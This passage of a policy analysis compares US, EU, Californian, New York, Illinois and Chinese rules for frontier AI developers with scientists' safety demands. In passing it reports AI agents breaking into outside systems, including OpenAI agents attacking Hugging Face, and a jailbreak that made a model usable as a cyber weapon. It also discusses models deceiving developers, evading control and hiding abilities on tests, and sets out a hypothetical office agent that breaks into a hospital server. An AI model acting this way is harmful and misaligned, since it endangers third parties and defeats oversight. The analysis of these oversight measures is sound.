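| June–December 2026 | Members of Congress put forward several frontier AI bills | Bill or draft |

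### Biden's reporting duty

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six days after the scientists published their first paper. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protections for the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

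The order's reporting rules came close to the registration and supercomputer monitoring proposed in the scientists' papers. Companies had to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 modern chips. Such a cluster could train a model large enough to require reporting in about a month. If companies reported honestly, the government would know about both the cluster and the model. But officials received test results rather than access to the models, and the order gave them no power to stop a company that reported something alarming.

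The duty was also easy to remove because Congress had never voted on it. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that day and did not replace the reporting duty.

The government also had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its standards institute, NIST, access to major new models to test before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements left out some frontier developers and didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

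### A review that developers can refuse

Trump's officials spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI. That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, writes Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design a review of new models, but not the companies that build them. The review has four steps:

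1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
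4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access could help a utility or a bank, for example, to find and fix its weak points before attackers can use the same model.

The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) places the 30 days before a model's public release, but under the order they come before the partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer.

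The review covers much less than the scientists wanted, because the tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that was good at deceiving its developers, would not be covered if it was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days are also tied to a planned release, so nothing prompts a review of a model that a company intends to keep for itself, although developers can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development. Thirty days may be enough for a fixed set of hacking tests, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

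Developers can also decline to take part in the review. This part of Trump's order cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will have gaps if major developers stay away or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. It also notes that companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design and training data, which gives them a reason to refuse. The government would also be storing sensitive details about the strongest models on its own computers, which hackers might target.

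The agencies finished the framework for the review by their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft.

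There is a decent reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities on them, and hackers might learn which attacks worry the government most. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because outsiders can't tell which companies take part, how many models have reached the threshold, or what officials did about them. The scientists asked for if-then commitments that outsiders could scrutinise, which isn't possible while the threshold is secret.

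### Can Washington block a release?

The June order does not let the government block a model, but officials did control several releases that month without using the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a 4 December issue of the newsletter Transformer, is therefore partly right to describe a bill requiring approval before release as formalising "the Trump administration's current approach".

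The order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June was an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it can impose the requirement immediately, without first consulting the public on a rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter applied to foreign users anywhere in the world.

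Officials then relaxed the restrictions in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, they exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

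OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 26 June that it was restricting its new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information. No published order required OpenAI to agree. But two weeks before the announcement, the government had taken a rival's newest products off the market within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

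#### How strong the legal authority is

Trump's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to what officials do under that section of the June order, so they keep the powers they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on two of those powers. A 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

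Mayer Brown explains why a court might find that the department stretched both powers. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the technology or source code behind it. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

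In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face. He thinks it is strongest for the model's weights, but those never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. He adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls within weeks, which may have left the court with little to decide.

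The two sides also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. Outsiders can't settle this because the government never published its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the order came a few months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led some to suspect that officials were targeting the company.

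#### Releases since July

No later release is publicly known to have needed a licence or official approval. The best-documented delays since then were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, and Anthropic later delayed its latest model by six weeks. Officials may also have reviewed models under the August framework, which would further support Hashim and colleagues' description, but the framework's secrecy makes this impossible to check.

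The federal government therefore has no standing rule requiring approval before release. In June 2026 it required approval of one company and requested it from another, and it could try either again. The episode partly meets the scientists' demand that governments be ready to halt dangerous systems. It showed that officials can act in an afternoon, but the letter restricted only foreigners' access.

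### The accord of 29 September

In September 2026, an AI researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". But on 29 September he signed an accord on AI safety at the White House with six executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord.

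The accord has four voluntary commitments. The companies promised to set up robust internal controls, to have independent external auditors assess whether the controls work, and to create a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. Later deadlines suggest that the fourth commitment is to have an internal team that monitors safety. The accord has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding".

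It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. This is a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
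| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

The dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The companies also write the standards that the auditors will use. Because the accord calls for an audit of the controls, an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows all its own rules while its model remains dangerous. The scientists wanted auditors to test the models themselves.

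The word "hire" may also be a problem, because an auditor paid by a company has a reason to keep that company happy. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord may change more at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which are not known to have evaluators working inside their offices as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

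### The case for voluntary measures

The administration's argument is partly economic. In his June order, Trump credited the AI industry's growth to his removal of "bureaucratic constraints", and in September he promised never to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He also sees AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. He trusts the companies to behave because "they understand that they have to self-police."

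Speed is a better argument, though Trump doesn't seem to have emphasized it. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, and the agencies designed their review of new models in two months. A law takes much longer to pass and then to start working. Methods of testing AI also change quickly, and officials can revise a voluntary framework without waiting for Congress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research.

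The argument about China is weaker than it looks. Trump said on the day of the accord that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, American companies could take more time for testing and still be ahead. Self-policing also has a poor record, since companies have weakened several of their earlier promises when they became inconvenient. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

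In June, the administration sent Anthropic a letter rather than rely on self-policing. Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may have no option but private, one-off orders like that one. This is a strong argument for broader rules even for people who dislike regulation, because a company can plan for a published rule but not for an unexpected letter.

### What the companies want

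Some of the companies now want binding rules. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to legislate before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists its requests:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules on reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, and prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls
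- mandatory tests of a model's alignment that it must pass before deployment

Much of this matches the scientists' demands for evaluations, security and incident reports. The written notice would have applied to OpenAI's own agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July. But the list contains no minimum for safety research and nothing on liability, at a time when OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over harm to users. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether a model had passed. The last request would amount to something like a licence to release a model if the government judged, but would be closer to what OpenAI already does if the company judged its own models.

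OpenAI had said in June that government vetting of customers shouldn't become the default. The two positions are compatible because a company can object to informal pressure and still accept a published test that applies equally to its rivals. Stanciuc is suspicious for another reason. She writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and suggests it's the kind a well-funded developer can meet. It's reasonable to worry about small companies, but the scientists' exemption for small, predictable models would remove most of that worry.

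OpenAI also supported four California bills, two of which the state's governor had signed the day before. The company calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states set rules that add up to a national standard and Congress then writes that standard into federal law.

Anthropic has asked more directly for the government to have the power to block models. When it took Fable 5 offline, it said the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein points out that only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for such a power and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Even at the signing of the accord, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

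### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act two days after Trump's June order, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That version would have based developers' duties on their size and required audits, risk assessments and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and two stronger proposals appeared in early December.

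| Bill | Main requirements | Which of the scientists' demands it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency and outside audits; a voluntary federal testing programme; a three-year override of state laws on AI model development | Audits and reporting, in part | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by independent organisations; government power to block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations; power to halt a release | Revised bill from Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined |
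| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended acts | Evaluations, liability, human oversight, power to halt | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent organisations; government approval before release | Evaluations and licensing | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
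| Senate bill on early access | 45 days of government access to models | Evaluations, in part | Ted Cruz blocked it |

None of the five texts is known to include the one-third demand or to require a full safety case. They differ in how they treat state laws. The Great American AI Act would override them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed up to July, but considers it harmful as written, mainly because of this override. The three newest texts would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

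The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the 2024 paper's proposals. Officials would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The MONITOR Act requires approval only for release, so a developer could avoid scrutiny by keeping its strongest model for internal use. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to limit how quickly their models improve and to keep people meaningfully involved in research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

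Its liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. It is meant for claimants such as a hospital whose records an AI office agent took offline. The hospital would not have to rely on the consumer-protection laws that states are using against OpenAI.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the delayed measures would begin in December 2028. A rule written for the models of 2026 could be badly out of date by then. Anthropic says the pace of AI progress may already have doubled.

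### After the November elections

Congress had done little with such bills before the elections. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and let companies challenge a decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and in October they still seemed far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026),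 in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Every bill that hasn't passed by then expires, so Schiff and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, probably to Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat. Her principles for a law, published in October, include federal safety standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and mandatory reports of serious failures. She left the penalties for later negotiation, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

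A strong bill therefore has a much better chance of a hearing and a committee vote. It will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Among Republicans, Celeste Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act, and Brett Guthrie, the outgoing chair of the House committee that handles most technology bills, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

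State laws could be the hardest part of any deal. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "patchwork" of state rules, but the newest bills have dropped a provision many Republicans wanted, which would have overridden state laws. Trump could also veto a bill that he thinks would stifle the industry. But he has signed an accord that includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". He would find it easier to accept a law requiring audits and incident reports than one requiring licences, and the companies have already agreed to the audits.

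### Did the scientists' papers influence Washington?

There is no clear evidence that the scientists' papers influenced these measures. The first paper came out too late to have much effect on Biden's order, a long document that officials had been preparing for months. Trump's June order cites no research and deals almost entirely with hacking, and Bullock links the administration's change of mind to Mythos. The September accord followed a month of resignations, incidents and warnings from inside the industry.

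The newest bills resemble the scientists' demands, especially on outside evaluators and the power to halt. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them, because others had proposed similar measures first. Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues published their case for licences that July. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he spent four years learning from "experts, companies and researchers", but he does not single out these two papers as his reason to legislate.

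Coauthors Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before the first paper appeared, and argued for government oversight of powerful AI. They may have influenced senators before the papers existed, which makes the papers' own effect even harder to isolate.

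## Which governments have made any of the demands law?

The European Union, California, China and South Korea brought binding rules for AI developers into force while the US Congress debated its bills. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in 2027. These laws mainly require developers to assess and report risks. None sets a minimum share of research money for safety or requires companies to get permission before training a dangerous model.

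The laws are easier to compare when applied to the same model. Suppose the developer of the office agent in the earlier liability example earns $20 billion a year. The company trains the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it internally for three months and then sells it. Six weeks later, the agent breaks into the hospital's server, causing one death and a $50 million loss, as in that example.

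### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in American state laws, and a cluster of 100,000 modern chips would reach the EU threshold in about three days.

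Since 2 August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity

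Models that were already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes a framework that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and promises to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if the model meets them. This is an if-then commitment with a stopping rule, but the company chooses the level of risk at which it must stop, as in the Seoul pledges.

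By the time it releases a model, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on it. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, though it isn't called one. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while trained evaluators are scarce.

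The Code also has a requirement that loosely resembles the one-third demand. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The Code does not set a percentage. It also expects companies to keep out insiders and non-state attackers, which is a lower standard than the protection against state-level hackers that the scientists wanted.

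OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Signing is voluntary, so the Code's details count as a voluntary pledge on the five-grade scale, but this pledge carries more weight than most because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the regulator that it complies by other means.

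#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, get access to a model for testing and require safety measures. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. As a last resort, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but this halting power covers sales rather than training.

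In 2026, a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

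The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

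No fine, compulsory test or recall had become public by early December. The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, which *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". That is a sensible way to begin with companies that cooperate, and four months is not long for a new regulator. But it is still unclear whether the Commission would take a popular American model off the market.

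#### Models that nobody sells

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, argues that it is therefore doubtful that the safety duties applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because those models were still in internal testing. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

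The gap is narrower than it first appears, because a company that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission when it expects to cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. The Code's signatories also promise to manage risks during development. The gap remains for models that their developers never intend to sell, and these may soon matter most.

#### The hospital case in Europe

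The developer of the office agent would have to notify the Commission around the start of training, if not earlier. If it had signed the Code, it would then write its framework, bring in outside testers and send the AI Office its justification for release. After the patient's death, it would have ten days to file a first report, or two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, which might include a hospital.

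The maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. The Commission could impose it only for an intentional or negligent breach of the duties. If the company had met all its duties and the accident still happened, it would owe nothing under the Act, though the patient's family might have a claim under product liability law.

### California: a veto, then a weaker law

California came close to adopting many of the scientists' demands in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the whole system down before they began training. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor,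 and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a model covered by the bill.

If a model caused death or major damage, its developer could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

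Bengio, Hinton and Russell, with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, wrote to California's leaders in August 2024 in support of the AI safety bill SB 1047, which they considered the minimum for effective regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

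Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI was developing.

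The point about small models is partly right, since the cost of any given ability falls quickly, but new dangerous abilities usually appear first in the biggest models. The point about settings applies to software that makes medical or hiring decisions, but much less to a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that model's abilities are dangerous wherever it runs.

Newsom's later conduct also suggests that size was not the decisive issue. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which focuses even more on the largest developers. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 but puts most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases, which SB 53 does not do.

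#### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and involving weapons, cyberattacks or certain crimes carried out by a model without human supervision, or a model that evades control. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally.

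With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. California's law therefore covers internal models more clearly than the EU's does, though officials receive only a summary.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so breaking a promise made there now carries a legal penalty. But the law sets no standard for what the framework must promise, and a company can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. The law may even discourage ambitious commitments, since a company can be penalized for breaking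 any promise it adds.

OpenAI may have broken a rule it had largely written itself. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. They protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks get this protection. Other employees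 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

#### What lawmakers removed

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 in its last round of amendments. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they satisfied opponents by removing provisions that included independent audits from 2030, protection for contractors and publication of the risk assessments for internal models. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final law does not require a licence, allow the government to stop a release, provide for monitoring of supercomputers or create liability for the harm a model does.

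Lawmakers narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. A theft of model weights now counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that because of the narrowing, the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face within a year, and that Wiener now calls the change a mistake.

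OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too weak. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has investigated the attack anyway. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company for deceptive safety claims and for developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53 and doesn't depend on a list of reportable incidents. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

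#### The hospital case in California

The office agent's developer would need a published framework from the time it began training. It would send the state a summary of the risks during the three months of internal use. It would publish its transparency report at release, but nobody would check the model before customers got it.

After the break-in, the developer would have 15 days from discovery to report a "loss of control" that caused a death. It would have 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if other patients were in imminent danger. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the agent had only gone too far in carrying out a customer's payroll job. If no one at the hospital had been harmed, the developer would probably not have to report anything, because $50 million is far below the $1 billion threshold.

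The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million, which this company earns in about 26 minutes. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million also have to report incidents, but the section on civil penalties applies only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026.

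The amended RAISE Act does not include the ban on dangerous releases. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. New York had already copied California's definitions almost word for word, which is decent evidence for that view. The copying also means that any narrow definition in California's law is likely to be in New York's too.

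The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has been enacted but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It is stricter than California's act in a few places. A company must describe its safety practices "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. That period starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by postponing a formal finding. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting rules without going back to the legislature. But the amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

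New York also comes closer to requiring registration. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the information the scientists wanted governments to have about which models exist and what data went into them.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent audits. The act starts in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework don't begin until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the result within 30 days. These audits, like those in the federal accord,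 don't guarantee that anyone will test the models directly.

If the hospital break-in happened in December 2026, neither act would apply. If it happened in the spring of 2027, New York would require the developer to have a disclosure statement already, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for not having one, and to report the death within 72 hours. The penalty for a first failure to report could be up to $1 million. Illinois has the same deadline and the same maximum penalty for a first violation, but no auditor would examine the company until 2028.

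#### Has Washington displaced the state laws?

Federal action has displaced none of these laws so far. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But only a court or Congress can override a state law, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would do so. Hochul and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed their laws after Trump's order.

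California and New York have left room for a federal system. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both states can accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule, so a company could follow one reporting procedure. The risk is that Congress replaces the state duties with something weaker.

Some conservatives support keeping these duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first step, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop there.

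### China's approval before launch

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires developers to get government approval before they release some AI services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, provincial officials examine the application and test the model before the national office decides. Hundreds of services have completed the process.

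A 2024 technical standard indicates what the assessment involves. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its staff check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or socialist values, then discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongs.

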